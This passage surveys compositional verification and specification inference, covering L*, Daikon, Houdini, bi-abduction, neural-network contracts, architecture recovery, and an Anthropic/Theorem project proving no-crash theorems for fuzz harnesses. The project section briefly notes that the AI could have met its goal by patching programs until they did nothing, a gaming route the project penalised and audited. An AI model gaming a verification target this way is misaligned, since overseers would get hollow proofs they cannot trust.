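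Păsăreanu and colleagues then selected some of the harder properties and improved the method. Their version of L* begins with only a few of the components' shared actions and adds others as needed. This made a large difference for software from NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers, in which several users compete for shared resources. With three users and two components, the original method had reached a 377-state assumption when it hit the 30-minute limit. The improved method finished in 12 seconds with an eight-state assumption.

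They also compared the improved method, dividing each system into all its parts, with whole-system checking. These are the results for the largest version of each system:

| System and property | Divided | Whole |
|---|---|---|
| Petrol station, 5 customers | 5.3 MB, 46.9 s | 6.3 MB, 0.8 s |
| Chiron, property 1, 5 artists | 7.8 MB, 6.6 s | 13.4 MB, 1.2 s |
| Chiron, property 2, 5 artists | did not finish | 15.7 MB, 1.5 s |
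| Mars Exploration Rovers, 6 users | 47.1 MB, 91.8 s | ran out of memory |

Of the 16 combinations of system, property and size, division used less memory in seven, was faster in one, and did not finish in three. The case where it was faster matters most for scaling, because the whole-system check failed there.

The choice of boundary mattered too. For Chiron's second property, checking the system as just two components did finish, in 18 seconds and with a three-state assumption, but it used 164 MB of memory, about ten times as much as checking the whole system at once.

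### Automated proofs in 2025 and 2026

These experiments used systems with a fixed number of parts. If a protocol has to work for any number of computers, no model checker can list all the states, so engineers look for an invariant that every step of the system preserves. Such invariants become very complicated in large systems. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Dardik and Kang, 2025) instead finds a separate invariant for each component, which only that component's steps have to preserve. Joining these invariants with "and" gives an invariant for the whole system.

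The running example is a simple version of two-phase commit, a protocol that databases use to decide whether to save a change. Several resource managers each report when they are ready, and a transaction manager then sends them all the same command, either commit or abort. A resource manager that has not yet reported can also abort without sending a message. The property to prove is that no resource manager aborts while another commits.

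The proof for the resource managers needs to assume only that the transaction manager orders a commit only after all of them have reported ready, and that it never orders both a commit and an abort. Once a resource manager has reported ready, it can no longer abort by itself. If it aborts before then, it can never report ready, so the transaction manager will never order a commit. The proof can therefore leave out how the transaction manager keeps its records.

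Dardik and Kang also applied their method to a protocol used at MongoDB, a database company. No existing automatic method could find an invariant for it, but theirs found one with some human help. This is better evidence for division than the 2008 results, but it comes from only one protocol, and people had designed its components.

Language models can now do much of the work of writing proofs, but popular benchmarks mostly test proofs about single routines. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* reports that the best score on DafnyBench, where models restore missing annotations to Dafny programs, rose from about 68% to 89%. The thesis calls this task localized repair. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) has 12,504 tasks in which models write both programs and proofs. It split the larger DafnyBench files into tasks that each contain one method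 and its dependencies. High scores on such tasks are weak evidence that a model can choose contracts that fit together. *Re:Form* (2025) introduced a benchmark for this harder problem, made by chaining simple functions so that each one's specification has to suit the next.

### What a system needs for the rules to help

The frame rule helps only if code has a bounded footprint. If a routine may touch all of memory, nothing remains for R to describe. The procedure-call rule needs a small interface with a contract much simpler than the code behind it, since otherwise callers could reason from the code just as easily. Assume-guarantee reasoning needs an assumption much simpler than the part it stands for, and some systems have no such assumption. Corbett and Avrunin warned in *Towards Scalable Compositional Analysis* (1994) that a system of many tightly coupled processes may have no division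 into components that are both small enough to check and simply connected to the rest. Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani applied the method to large verification problems in *You assume, we guarantee* (1998) and found that success depended critically on building suitable simplified models of the parts.

Algorithms can do some of this work. L* found assumptions that nobody had written, although people had defined the components and shared actions it started with. *Decomposing Formal Specifications Into Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Hierarchical System Design* (Filippidis, 2019) describes a method that constructs a specification for each component and removes the variables that the component does not need. This automates a form of information hiding, but the method requires a specification of the whole system.

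These results weaken the premise that verification needs designed modularity, in cases where an interface only has to support a proof. But they also suggest that useful boundaries may be hard to find by search. Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke tried every two-way division of systems that people had already built from separate parts, and few of those divisions let them verify anything larger than they could verify as a whole.

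## Inferring missing specifications from what a program does

L* can infer an assumption only after someone has stated the property to prove, and most programs come without a stated property. Their programmers knew roughly what each routine was supposed to do but wrote down only the code. Researchers have tried to recover the missing contracts either from records of the program running or from the code itself.

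### Guessing invariants from test runs

*Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution* (Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues, 2001) presented a tool called Daikon. Daikon adds instructions to a program to record the values of variables at the start and end of each routine and, optionally, at the top of each loop. It then tests a fixed list of candidate formulas, such as "x is constant", "x ≤ y", "y = ax + b" and "the list is in ascending order", on every suitable combination of up to three variables. The variables include some that Daikon derives, such as the length and sum of a list. Daikon discards a candidate as soon as one record contradicts it.

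One of their tests was a routine from a textbook by David Gries that adds up the n entries of a list b and stores the result in s. Suppose the first three runs end like this:

| Run | n | Length of b | s | Sum of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 31 | 31 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | −4 | −4 |
| 3 | 13 | 13 | 52 | 52 |

The candidate "s > n" holds on the first run and fails on the second. "n is odd" holds on all three runs and fails only when the program is run on a list of even length. "s = sum of b" and "n = length of b" never fail.

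Some candidates fit the recorded values only by chance, so Daikon also estimates the probability of each one holding by chance. In the published examples, it reported only candidates for which this probability was below 1%. Suppose the recorded values of a variable x fall in a range of 201 consecutive integers that includes 0, but none of them is 0. If all 201 integers were equally likely, the chance of k records all missing 0 would be (200/201)ᵏ. That is 61% for 100 records and 0.7% for 1,000, so Daikon would report "x ≠ 0" only in the second case.

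Ernst and colleagues ran the routine on 100 random lists of 7 to 13 numbers. Daikon recovered the textbook's postcondition and loop invariants, but it also reported that 7 ≤ n ≤ 13. That bound was true of the tests but not of the routine, which can add up 3 numbers or 3,000 equally well. The chance test could not remove it because the lengths in the tests stopped at 7 and 13. When the researchers drew the lengths from a distribution without such sharp limits, the false bound disappeared and the output almost matched the textbook.

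Daikon also found a condition that Gries had left out, that n equals the length of b. But the same code could add up the first n entries of a longer list, and if the tests had included that case, Daikon would have eliminated the condition.

### Learning the order of calls

Some rules concern several routines together. A server program, for example, has to create a socket (an endpoint for communication), attach it to an address, listen, accept connections and finally close it. Ammons, Bodík and Larus (2002), in *Mining Specifications*, inferred rules like this from traces, which are records of the calls that running programs make to a library. Their method has four steps:

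1. Record each call with its arguments and result.
2. Group the calls that handle the same object, and give the object a standard name so that socket 7 and socket 10 look alike.
3. Learn an automaton, a set of states with permitted calls leading from one to another. The learner merges states that are likely to lead to the same short sequences of calls.
4. Remove the transitions that a run is unlikely to take.

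Because of the merging, the automaton also accepts sequences that are not in the traces, such as a server handling more connections than any recorded server did. This generalization is a guess. Ammons and colleagues cite a theorem by E. Mark Gold that correct examples alone are not enough, in general, to identify an automaton's language, since any finite set of examples from an infinite language also fits a finite language.

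Their socket program has a bug that makes it return early in one rare case and leave the socket open. If the traces don't include that case, the automaton will require every socket to be closed, and a verifier that examines all paths through the code can use this rule to find the bug. A specification mined from a faulty program can therefore expose the fault, as long as the fault is rare.

In their main experiment, Ammons and colleagues studied how programs for the X11 windowing system claim the "selection" used for copying and pasting. According to the manual, a program must pass on the timestamp of the event that prompted the claim. The miner failed to find this rule when it learned from all the programs at once, because too many of them broke it.

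The researchers then processed 16 programs one at a time. An expert approved a specification based on the first, and the tool checked each new trace against the current version. Four traces passed and needed no inspection. The expert inspected the rest. Six had failed only because the specification was still too narrow. The other five broke the rule, of which two revealed real bugs and three came from programs that used the selection harmlessly for another purpose. The final automaton had six states and nine transitions and closely matched the manual. But the expert had decided which traces to trust and had removed the rare transitions by hand, because there was too little data to do this automatically.

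### Proving the guesses

A property inferred from a program's runs may fail on the next run. *Automatic Generation and Checking of Program Specifications* (Nimmer, 2002) proposed combining automatic inference with an automatic checker. *Houdini, an Annotation Assistant for ESC/Java* (Flanagan and Leino, 2000) introduced a tool, Houdini, that needs no test runs. It generates thousands of simple candidate preconditions, postconditions and invariants and inserts them into a program. The ESC/Java checker then examines each routine, assuming that the other routines meet their contracts. Houdini deletes every candidate that ESC/Java cannot confirm and repeats the check until no more candidates fail.

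Houdini has to repeat the check because guesses depend on one another. Suppose routine f passes its argument on to routine g, and Houdini guesses that neither ever receives null, Java's marker for a missing object. If ESC/Java finds a call that may pass null to f, Houdini drops the guess about f. In the next round, ESC/Java can no longer rule out that f passes null to g, so Houdini drops the guess about g too. The guesses left at the end form the largest set that ESC/Java can confirm together. This reasoning is circular, but it is sound by induction over time because the guesses must also hold when the program starts. The same argument worked for the two processes that copied each other's zeros.

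On a program of 36,000 lines, Houdini made 25,703 guesses, of which 31% survived. Some of these were trivial, such as the claim that a list's length is at least −1. On three smaller programs, the inferred contracts cut ESC/Java's warnings from 56 to 11, from 252 to 41 and from 1,250 to 545. These results are not quite proofs, because ESC/Java's designers deliberately let it miss some errors to keep it simple.

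Houdini learns a routine's preconditions from the calls to it, so it needs the surrounding program. Bi-abduction, the technique for inferring a routine's footprint, needs only the routine and the contracts of whatever it calls. Calcagno, Distefano and colleagues (2011), in *Compositional Shape Analysis by means of Bi-Abduction*, describe it as solving for two unknowns at once:

A * M ⊢ G * F

Here A is what the analysis knows about memory just before a call, G is the called routine's precondition, and ⊢ means "implies". M is the missing memory that the call needs, and F is the frame, the memory that the call leaves alone.

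In their example, a routine p receives a list y, creates a one-element list x, and calls foo(x, y). The precondition of foo is list(x) * list(y), which means that x and y are lists in separate memory. The analysis starts p with no assumptions, so the only fact established before the call is x ↦ nil, where nil marks the end of a list. The missing part M is list(y), which becomes the precondition of p. If p had also created a cell z holding 3, then z ↦ 3 would be the frame. A second pass computes postconditions and removes any incorrect preconditions inferred in the first.

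Earlier analyses of this kind had handled at most about 10,000 lines of code, and only for a restricted family of programs. Calcagno and colleagues ran theirs on open-source projects, including one with more than three million lines. The analysis proved nothing about some procedures, but it treats each procedure separately, so those failures did not invalidate its results for others.

### When a fault becomes the specification

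The main objection to all these methods is that they recover what a program does, which may not be what anyone wanted. Suppose the loop in the summing routine mistakenly stops one entry too early. Daikon can report that i = n − 1 at the end and that s is the sum of the first i entries. Both statements will hold in every test run, and a prover will confirm them. If the team adopts them as the contract, repairing the loop will violate it.

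Proof can remove false guesses about a program's specification, but not guesses that accurately describe unintended behaviour. Flanagan and Leino give the example of a routine that returns the first character of a text, whose programmer intends callers never to pass null. If even one call might pass null, Houdini deletes that precondition, and the warning appears inside the routine instead of at the faulty call.

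One reply is to treat what most programs do as correct. This works when many programs use the same interface and few misuse it, but the method already needed an expert when there were five violations among 16 X11 programs. For the summing routine, there is no majority to compare against. In 424 student solutions to one programming exercise, Ernst and colleagues found that programs with low grades tended to show fewer of eight relevant invariants. But they had chosen those eight from the programs with full marks, so the selection itself produced some of the correlation.

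Comparing the invariants inferred from two versions of a program can show what an edit changed without anyone having to decide what is correct. In another of Ernst and colleagues' experiments, two programmers added a feature to a 563-line program for replacing text. Most invariants stayed the same, and the programmers expected a difference that appeared between the new routine and the one they had copied. Such a comparison gives good evidence that an edit has not broken something else, but it misses any fault present in both versions.

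Human review can find existing bugs. The same two programmers believed that one loop always ran at least once, but Daikon's output contradicted this. They looked up the runs responsible and found an index pointing past the end of a 100-entry array, a bug that had apparently gone unnoticed despite a suite of 5,542 tests. They recognised it because they could compare the output with what they expected. Review takes time, though. Inspecting 100 of Houdini's warnings on the largest program took nine hours and revealed three errors.

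The objection is weakest when an inferred contract is only a step towards proving something else. ESC/Java checks for errors such as using a null value or reading past the end of an array, which are faults in almost any program. The inferred contracts need not reflect what anyone intended, as long as they are true and together imply that the program never crashes. Only that final property has to come from outside the program, as the premise about specifications requires.

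### Specifications written by language models

Unlike Daikon, language models can read comments, documentation and requirements in English. According to *Intent Formalization* (2026), model-written postconditions caught one in eight of the real bugs in Defects4J, a collection from large Java projects. Daikon had missed some of these bugs. In these early results, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama. The paper also argues that a single well-chosen invariant for a data type can replace hundreds of specifications for separate functions, which would leave people far less to review.

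Judging these specifications is difficult. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points out that benchmarks usually check only whether a given program satisfies them. A postcondition that requires nothing always passes this check. Proving that a specification is equivalent to a trusted one would show that it is correct, but even the best models rarely manage such proofs.

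*Beyond Postconditions* (2025) measures soundness and completeness instead. A contract is sound if a verifier can prove it for the original program, and complete if the verifier then rejects every mutant (a copy of the program with a small deliberate error). The earlier postcondition for sorting, which an empty list also met, is sound but incomplete. *Spec-Harness* (2026) scores preconditions and postconditions separately for soundness and completeness, so that each score indicates a particular repair.

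Scores fell when *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) added stricter tests based on "hacks", inputs that users of the programming-contest site Codeforces submit to break one another's solutions. The share of specifications that passed on the first attempt dropped from 77% to 58% for GPT-5.3 Codex, from 82% to 78% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 59% to 51% for Claude Opus 4.6. When GPT-5.3 Codex judged its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 that the tests had shown to be wrong, so it was not a reliable check on them.

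Specifications of whole systems have been harder for open-weight models. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested 25 such models on 26 specifications in TLA+, a language for describing concurrent systems. With the best of four prompting methods, 8.6% of attempts passed a model checker. No attempts passed with the other three, but the paper attributes this to failures such as missing modules and conflicting directories, so these results are weak evidence about how well the models can describe the systems.

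A model that reads faulty code may also copy the fault into its specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) introduced a benchmark that can measure this. It contains 1,403 contest programs, with at most one correct and two incorrect solutions per problem. Models can write specifications from the English description or from the code. A good specification should accept the correct solution and reject the incorrect ones.

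### Contracts from a network's activations

Neural networks rarely come with any requirements to read. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, called this a "lack of intent" and tried to infer contracts from which neurons are on (positive) or off (zero). Their example is a network with inputs x₁ and x₂ and two layers of two neurons:

- First layer: a = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and b = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
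- Second layer: c = max(0, 0.5a − 0.2b) and d = max(0, −0.5a + 0.1b)
- Outputs: y₁ = c − d and y₂ = d − c

The network chooses class 1 when y₁ > y₂. Suppose a is on and b is off, which means x₁ − x₂ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. Then c = 0.5a, which is positive, and d = 0, so y₁ is positive and y₂ is negative. This gives a contract with the precondition "x₁ > x₂ and x₁ ≤ −x₂" and the postcondition "the network chooses class 1". The contract covers infinitely many inputs but not every input in class 1. For example, the input (1, 0) is in class 1 but turns on both a and b. The input (4, 3) also turns on both but is not in class 1.

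For larger networks, Gopinath and colleagues used two methods. One starts with every neuron's on/off state on a single input and drops neurons from the pattern as long as a solver can still prove the conclusion. The other, which resembles Daikon, records a layer's on/off states on many inputs, learns a decision tree that predicts the output from them, and passes the resulting patterns to the solver.

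They tested the second method on a network with six hidden layers of 50 neurons from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One pattern in the fifth layer covered 109,417 of 384,221 sample inputs. The researchers used it as a contract between the two halves of the network, proving that the permitted inputs lead to the pattern and that the pattern leads to the required output. For one property, dividing the proof this way cut the time from 31 minutes to 7. For another, a direct proof had not finished after 12 hours, while the longest job in the divided proof took 2 hours and 10 minutes. This second divided proof also split the inputs into regions and checked them in parallel, so the pattern accounts for only part of the speedup.

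The 7-minute proof worked only after the researchers had fixed the on/off states of 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. A contract like that is much simpler than the neurons' exact values, but it still specifies nearly all of the layer's on/off states.

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes the successor tool, which also allows conditions on the neurons' values. On a small network that reads handwritten digits, a solver proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds. The proof covers only inputs whose pixel and neuron values stay within the ranges seen in the matching training images. The rule also concerns the ten-neuron last layer, so little computation was left to explain. For a rule about the digit 2 in the 32-neuron layer before it, the solver ruled out six of the other nine digits and ran out of time on the remaining three.

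Gopinath and colleagues also used the tool to predict when CLIP, a much larger model that matches images with captions, would classify cars and trucks correctly. This time they relied on data alone, without proofs. Their main rule for correct answers was right on every training image it matched, but on only 67% of the test images it matched. The published percentages imply that the test set had 100 correctly classified images and 49 misclassified ones, so a rule that selected test images at random would also have been right 67% of the time. Each image produced 263,168 activations, and the tool learned from only about 350 images. With so many possible rules and so little data, some rules will fit perfectly by luck, a problem Daikon's chance test was meant to address.

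A proved contract for a network can still describe a mistake. The 2019 study started with an image of a 1 that the digit network had read as a 2 and computed a region of images around it that the network misreads in the same way. The contract for that region guarantees the wrong answer. People can spot this error because they know what a 1 looks like. The conditions inferred for the aircraft network concerned distances, angles and speeds, and experts in the field confirmed that several were valid and previously unknown. A layer pattern in a larger model is harder to review because its conditions refer to neurons whose meaning nobody has established.

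## Recovering the architecture of undocumented software

Daikon and Houdini infer contracts for routines that a programmer has already defined. Engineers who take over a large program also need to know which files belong together and which parts may use which. Design documents should explain this, but many projects have none or only outdated ones. In *Comparing Software Architecture Recovery Techniques Using Accurate Dependencies* (2015), Lutellier, Chollak and colleagues estimate that an experienced engineer needs about 100 hours to reconstruct the architecture of a medium-sized program (70,000 to 280,000 lines of code).

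The code still contains much evidence of its architecture in its files, directories, names, calls, types and comments. Version-control history may also show which files people usually changed together. But the designers' reasons and prohibitions are gone. If no file in the user interface calls the database directly, the designers may have forbidden such calls, or nobody may have needed one yet. *Recover and RELAX* (Link, Behnamghader and colleagues, 2019) points out that some design decisions may never have reached the code. Recovery can therefore describe only the program's current architecture.

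### Clustering a dependency graph

Clustering tools start from a dependency graph, in which each file is a node and an edge joins two files if one uses the other. In C, include statements don't reliably show these dependencies, because a file can include another file's declarations without using them, or use a function without including the file that defines it. In Bash, a Unix command shell, the include statements revealed only 4 dependencies between files other than headers (files of shared declarations). When Lutellier and colleagues traced the functions and variables that the code used, they found 1,035.

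The tool then looks for a good partition, meaning a division of the files into clusters. Bunch, a tool that Spiros Mancoridis and colleagues published in 1999, scores each partition by its modularization quality. In the version of this measure that Lutellier and colleagues used, the score is:

MQ = Σᵢ 2μᵢ / (2μᵢ + εᵢ)

Here μᵢ is the number of edges inside cluster i, and εᵢ is the number that cross its boundary. An internal edge has both ends in the cluster and a crossing edge has one, so each fraction is the share of the cluster's edge ends that belong to internal edges. It is 1 if the cluster has no crossing edges and 0 if it has no internal ones.

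Suppose a program has six files, A to F, and seven edges: A–B, A–C, B–C, C–D, D–E, D–F and E–F. The graph consists of two triangles joined by the edge C–D. Here are the scores for two partitions:

| Partition | Cluster | Internal edges | Crossing edges | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | A, B | 1 | 2 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| | C, D | 1 | 4 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| | E, F | 1 | 2 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| | **Total** | | | **1.33** |
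| Triangles | A, B, C | 3 | 1 | 6/7 = 0.86 |
| | D, E, F | 3 | 1 | 6/7 = 0.86 |
| | **Total** | | | **1.71** |

The number of possible partitions grows from 203 for six files to more than 50 trillion for 20, so Bunch cannot try them all. It uses hill climbing, which moves one file at a time and keeps changes that raise the total score. Starting from the pairs, moving C in with A and B raises the total from 1.33 to 1.36, although it leaves D in a cluster of its own that scores 0. Moving D in with E and F then raises the total to 1.71. No further move helps, so the search stops. On a larger graph, it might stop at a partition that no single move can improve but that is far from the best.

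A high score does not show that a program has modules. Suppose instead that the six files form a ring, each depending on the next. All positions in the ring are alike, but dividing it into three pairs of neighbours scores 1.5, while leaving it whole scores only 1. The best partition therefore splits the ring, and the other way of pairing neighbours scores just as well.

### Patterns, names and topics

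ACDC, a tool from 2000, looks for particular patterns in the dependency graph. Its main pattern is a group of files that the rest of the program can reach only through one file, and it puts the group and that file in one cluster. Such a cluster is closer to a module with an interface than a group of densely connected files is, though the rest of the program may still depend on it in ways the graph doesn't record. ACDC also names each cluster after files in it.

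Other methods use the text of the code. ARC treats each file as a collection of words and groups files whose words suggest similar topics. RELAX, introduced by Link and colleagues, uses a classifier trained on labelled examples to sort files into categories such as graphics, networking and databases. A file full of words like "query" and "table" goes under databases. According to Link and colleagues, the code must contain comments or variable names that are meaningful and relevant to its purpose. RELAX cannot handle code with deliberately scrambled names.

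### Testing an engineer's guess

Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan (1995), in *Software Reflexion Models*, reversed the usual procedure. The engineer proposes an architecture, and a tool compares it with the code. The proposal consists of a set H of expected calls between modules and a map that assigns functions to modules. The tool applies the map to both ends of every actual call, which gives a set S of calls between modules. It then reports:

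- **agreements** (H ∩ S), calls that the engineer expected and the code contains;
- **surprises** (S \ H), calls that the code contains but the engineer did not expect;
- **absences** (H \ S), calls that the engineer expected but the tool did not find.

A developer who knew other Unix systems used the tool to study how NetBSD, a version of Unix with about 250,000 lines of code, manages virtual memory. The map needed only seven lines, one of which assigned every function in any file with "pager" in its name to a module called Pager. The developer had expected Pager to call the file system, but the tool found no such calls and instead found unexpected calls from the file system to Pager. The developer concluded that the file system contained optimisations that relied on information from Pager. This dependency matters to anyone planning to change either module.

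The largest case was Microsoft Excel, which had about 1.2 million lines of C. The University of Washington's *Case study* reports about 15,000 functions in roughly 400 files. A Microsoft engineer wanted to identify a component and extract it. For four weeks, the engineer revised a proposed architecture and compared it several times a day with almost 120,000 calls and references to shared data in the code. The proposed architecture had 15 modules, but the map from code to modules grew to more than 1,600 entries, according to *Extending and Managing Software Reflexion Models* (Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan, 1997). The engineer left many disagreements between the proposal and the code uninvestigated, almost all in parts of Excel that did not matter for the task.

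Murphy and Notkin (1996), in *Assisting an Experimental Reengineering of Excel with Reflexion Models*, report that the engineer could assess and plan the work faster and more confidently than would be expected with conventional techniques. The study had one engineer and no comparison group, so it is modest evidence about speed, but it is better evidence that a partial, task-specific model can be useful for a program too large for anyone to understand in full.

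Reflexion models can also provide evidence against a proposed architecture, whereas a clustering tool returns a partition for almost any graph. When Murphy and colleagues compared a student compiler written in Ada with a textbook design, they found surprises in the interactions between almost every pair of modules. This helped explain why students had found the compiler so hard to change.

### How accurate recovery is

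To measure a recovery technique's accuracy, researchers need a reference architecture they trust. In *A comparative analysis of software architecture recovery techniques*, Garcia, Ivkovic and Medvidovic (2013) collected eight carefully verified architectures for open-source systems and tested six techniques against them. ACDC and ARC usually did best, but even their accuracy was "surprisingly low". The scores that Link and colleagues list for the eight architectures average 56% for ACDC and 59% for ARC.

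These scores use MoJoFM, which is based on the fewest steps needed to turn the recovered partition into the reference. A step moves one file to another cluster or joins two clusters. MoJoFM divides this number of steps by the largest number that any partition would need, and subtracts the result from 1. If the two triangles in the six-file example are the reference, the three pairs need two steps (move C, move D). The worst partitions need four, so the pairs score 50%.

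The measure counts joining two clusters as one step, the same as moving one file, even when the clusters are large. It therefore penalizes partitions with too many clusters only lightly. Suppose developers divide 1,000 files into 10 equal modules and a tool splits each module into 10 pieces. Restoring the developers' modules takes 90 joins, while the worst partition needs 990 steps, so the tool scores 91% despite reporting 100 modules instead of 10.

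Lutellier and colleagues worked out the reference for Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, with its developers. When they showed one developer what ACDC had recovered, the developer replied that most of the clusters made no sense and suggested starting from the project's own module organisation. The researchers drew up a new draft from the directories and build files, checked it by hand, and revised it with Chromium's developers over two years of meetings and emails. Bash's sole maintainer reviewed the reference for that program.

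They then tested the same six techniques on five programs. ITK is a toolkit for analysing images, Hadoop processes large data sets, and ArchStudio is a tool for software architects. The first three percentages in each row are MoJoFM scores. The last column gives the proportion of the developers' modules that ACDC matched. A module counts as matched if it and one of ACDC's clusters share more than half the files of the larger of the two.

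| Program | Lines of code | Developers' modules | ACDC | Bunch | ARC | Modules ACDC matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 9.7 million | 67 | 70% | 70% | 45% | 22% |
| ITK | 1 million | 11 | 56% | 62% | 59% | 0% |
| Bash | 115,000 | 14 | 59% | 58% | 40% | 36% |
| Hadoop | 87,000 | 67 | 41% | 40% | 49% | 7% |
| ArchStudio | 55,000 | 57 | 77% | 62% | 62% | 56% |

(Bunch ran out of time on Chromium after 24 hours, so its score there is for an unfinished search.)

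The last column is the most relevant to recovering modules. ACDC scored 56% on ITK without matching any of its 11 modules. On Chromium it produced more than 2,000 clusters where the developers had 67, and still tied for the best MoJoFM score. Its result there scored 443 on modularization quality, the measure that Bunch tries to maximise. Each cluster can contribute at most 1 to that measure, so the architecture that Chromium's developers certified could not have scored above 67.

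Even these results somewhat overstate how well the techniques would work in practice, because Lutellier and colleagues tried many settings for several of them, including a range of cluster numbers chosen with knowledge of the reference architecture, and reported the best results. *The Value of Software Architecture Recovery for Maintenance* (2019) points out that engineers with an undocumented program have no reference to tune against. Lutellier, Chollak and colleagues followed the original study with a larger one, *Measuring the Impact of Code Dependencies on Software Architecture Recovery Techniques* (2017), which found that only ACDC consistently did better than k-means, a basic clustering algorithm.

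Part of the trouble may be the assumption that a program has one correct architecture. Experts can disagree about what it is. In Link and colleagues' figures, which include two reference architectures for Linux, ACDC scored 64% against one and 36% against the other. Scores also depend on the measure used. WCA, another clustering technique, scored 17% on Hadoop by MoJoFM but 81% by a2a, which *Software Architecture Recovery with Information Fusion* (2023) criticises for varying too little between good and bad results.

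### Recovery with language models

Language models can use names and comments more flexibly than a tool that counts words. In *ArchAgent*, Pan, Mao and colleagues (2026) combined a language model with static analysis, which examines code without running it, and reported significant improvements over existing benchmarks. Giving the model the dependency graph as well as the code made the architectures it recovered more accurate.

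Large programs often exceed the amount of text that a model can take in at once. *SemRef*, the tool in *Semantic-Enhanced Automatic Refinement of Architecture Recovery Results Using LLMs* (2026), therefore starts from a partition produced by ACDC, Bunch or a similar tool. It splits modules that are too large, merges those that are too small, and keeps correcting the result until it finds nothing more to fix. *Towards LLM-Assisted Architecture Recovery for Real-World ROS 2 Systems* (2026), which concerns robot software, warns that unconstrained models may also report components that the code does not support. It proposes working in stages and recording the evidence at each one, so that an engineer can trace a component back to the code.

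Recovery works much better when the program's boundaries are explicit. *Comparison of static analysis architecture recovery tools* (2025) tested nine tools on microservices, which are small programs that run separately and communicate over a network. None of the tools ran the code. The best had an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 means finding everything and reporting nothing false, and a combination of four reached 0.91. These figures are not comparable with MoJoFM scores. The task was also easier, because the developers had already separated the services.

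A more demanding test would be to rebuild a program from the recovered documents alone, which is the subject of *The Code of Theseus* (2026). A list of clusters would fail this test because it doesn't specify what each cluster has to do.

### From clusters to contracts

Nearly every method here relies on traces of human design. ARC and RELAX depend on words that programmers chose, and the NetBSD map depended on file names. Bunch ignores names, but the nodes in its graph are files, and a person decided which functions to put in each file. A network's weights come with labels such as "layer 7" or "attention head 3", which record how developers arranged the computation before training, not what any part learned to do. Bunch's method is the easiest to transfer to networks because it needs only a graph, and researchers have tried clustering the weights of trained networks.

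Even an accurate partition would be a hypothesis about how a program is organised, and it would not include the modules' contracts. A partition can also score well despite an exception that would ruin a proof. In the earlier example of the sorted list, a single outside write to the array was enough to break the invariant. If the list's code forms a cluster with 20 internal edges, that write adds one crossing edge and lowers the cluster's score only from 1 to 40/41, or about 0.98. If the graph records only calls, the write will not appear. Both the NetBSD developer and the Excel engineer began with calls and later added references to shared data.

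An engineer can still use a recovered partition to decide where to look. After finding the list cluster, the engineer can search the rest of the program for code that writes to the array, change any such code to use the list's operations, and then try to prove the invariant.

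## Proving properties of code that was never designed for proof

Two of the best-known verified programs, the operating-system kernel seL4 and the compiler CompCert, were built together with their proofs. Even so, seL4 took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify, according to Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) in *Pre-QED*. If code must always be built with proof in mind, almost no existing software can be verified.

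Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a large test of that assumption. In this project with the formal-methods company Theorem, Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Nobody had prepared these libraries for proof, but their developers had written tests for them.

### From a fuzz test to a theorem

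Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether any of them make it crash. A library does nothing until another program calls it, so its developers write a fuzz harness, a short program that passes the fuzzer's bytes to the library. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs these harnesses for many open-source projects. According to Lim and colleagues, who work at the National University of Singapore and are critical of the project, Anthropic and Theorem turned each harness into a theorem as follows:

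1. They compiled the harness and the library into a single program for RISC-V, a family of processors. The compiler added checks that turn invalid memory accesses and other undefined behaviour into crashes.
2. A tool combined the program with formal models of RISC-V and Linux, and generated the theorem that the program never crashes. Nobody wrote any part of this theorem by hand.
3. Claude wrote a proof in Rocq, a proof assistant, and Rocq's kernel checked it.
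4. When Claude found a real bug, it patched the library, and the tool generated a new theorem about the patched program.

The theorem covers every input smaller than 64 MB, and the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. For each one, the program must end normally, without an invalid memory access or a failed assertion, no matter how the modelled operating system responds or lays out the program's memory. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the model assumes a single thread, a fixed memory budget and no code loaded from other files.

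Claude could have met this goal by patching a program until it did nothing. To discourage that, the project penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and audited every patch.

Reports differ on the proofs' total size. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, and Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) give about 180 million lines. Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) gives a billion. Lim and colleagues and OpenNET agree that a typical proof has about 600,000 lines. If the proofs for all 239 of the project's harnesses were that long, they would total about 143 million lines, so 180 million is plausible if some proofs were much longer. A billion would require an average of more than four million lines per proof.

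The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes. Each harness had its own theorem and proof. Future work includes reusing proofs of code that several programs share and reducing the amount of text the model has to generate, which is the main running cost.

Claude found hundreds of bugs during this work. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers are unlikely to reach. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Where Claude changed the code, the theorem applies to the patched program, so users don't have the guarantee until they install the patch.

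### What the proofs could lean on

The developers did not design the libraries for proof, but people had designed much of what the proofs relied on. The RISC-V specification defines the effect of every instruction, so each step of a compiled program has an exact meaning.

The functions that survive compilation are supposed to follow a calling convention, which specifies where a caller puts the arguments and which registers (the processor's storage cells) must hold the same values afterwards. The convention works like a frame condition for registers, and engineers wrote it once for all programs. Someone proving facts about machine code can't assume that every function obeys the convention, because a bug can break it, but they know in advance what to try to prove.

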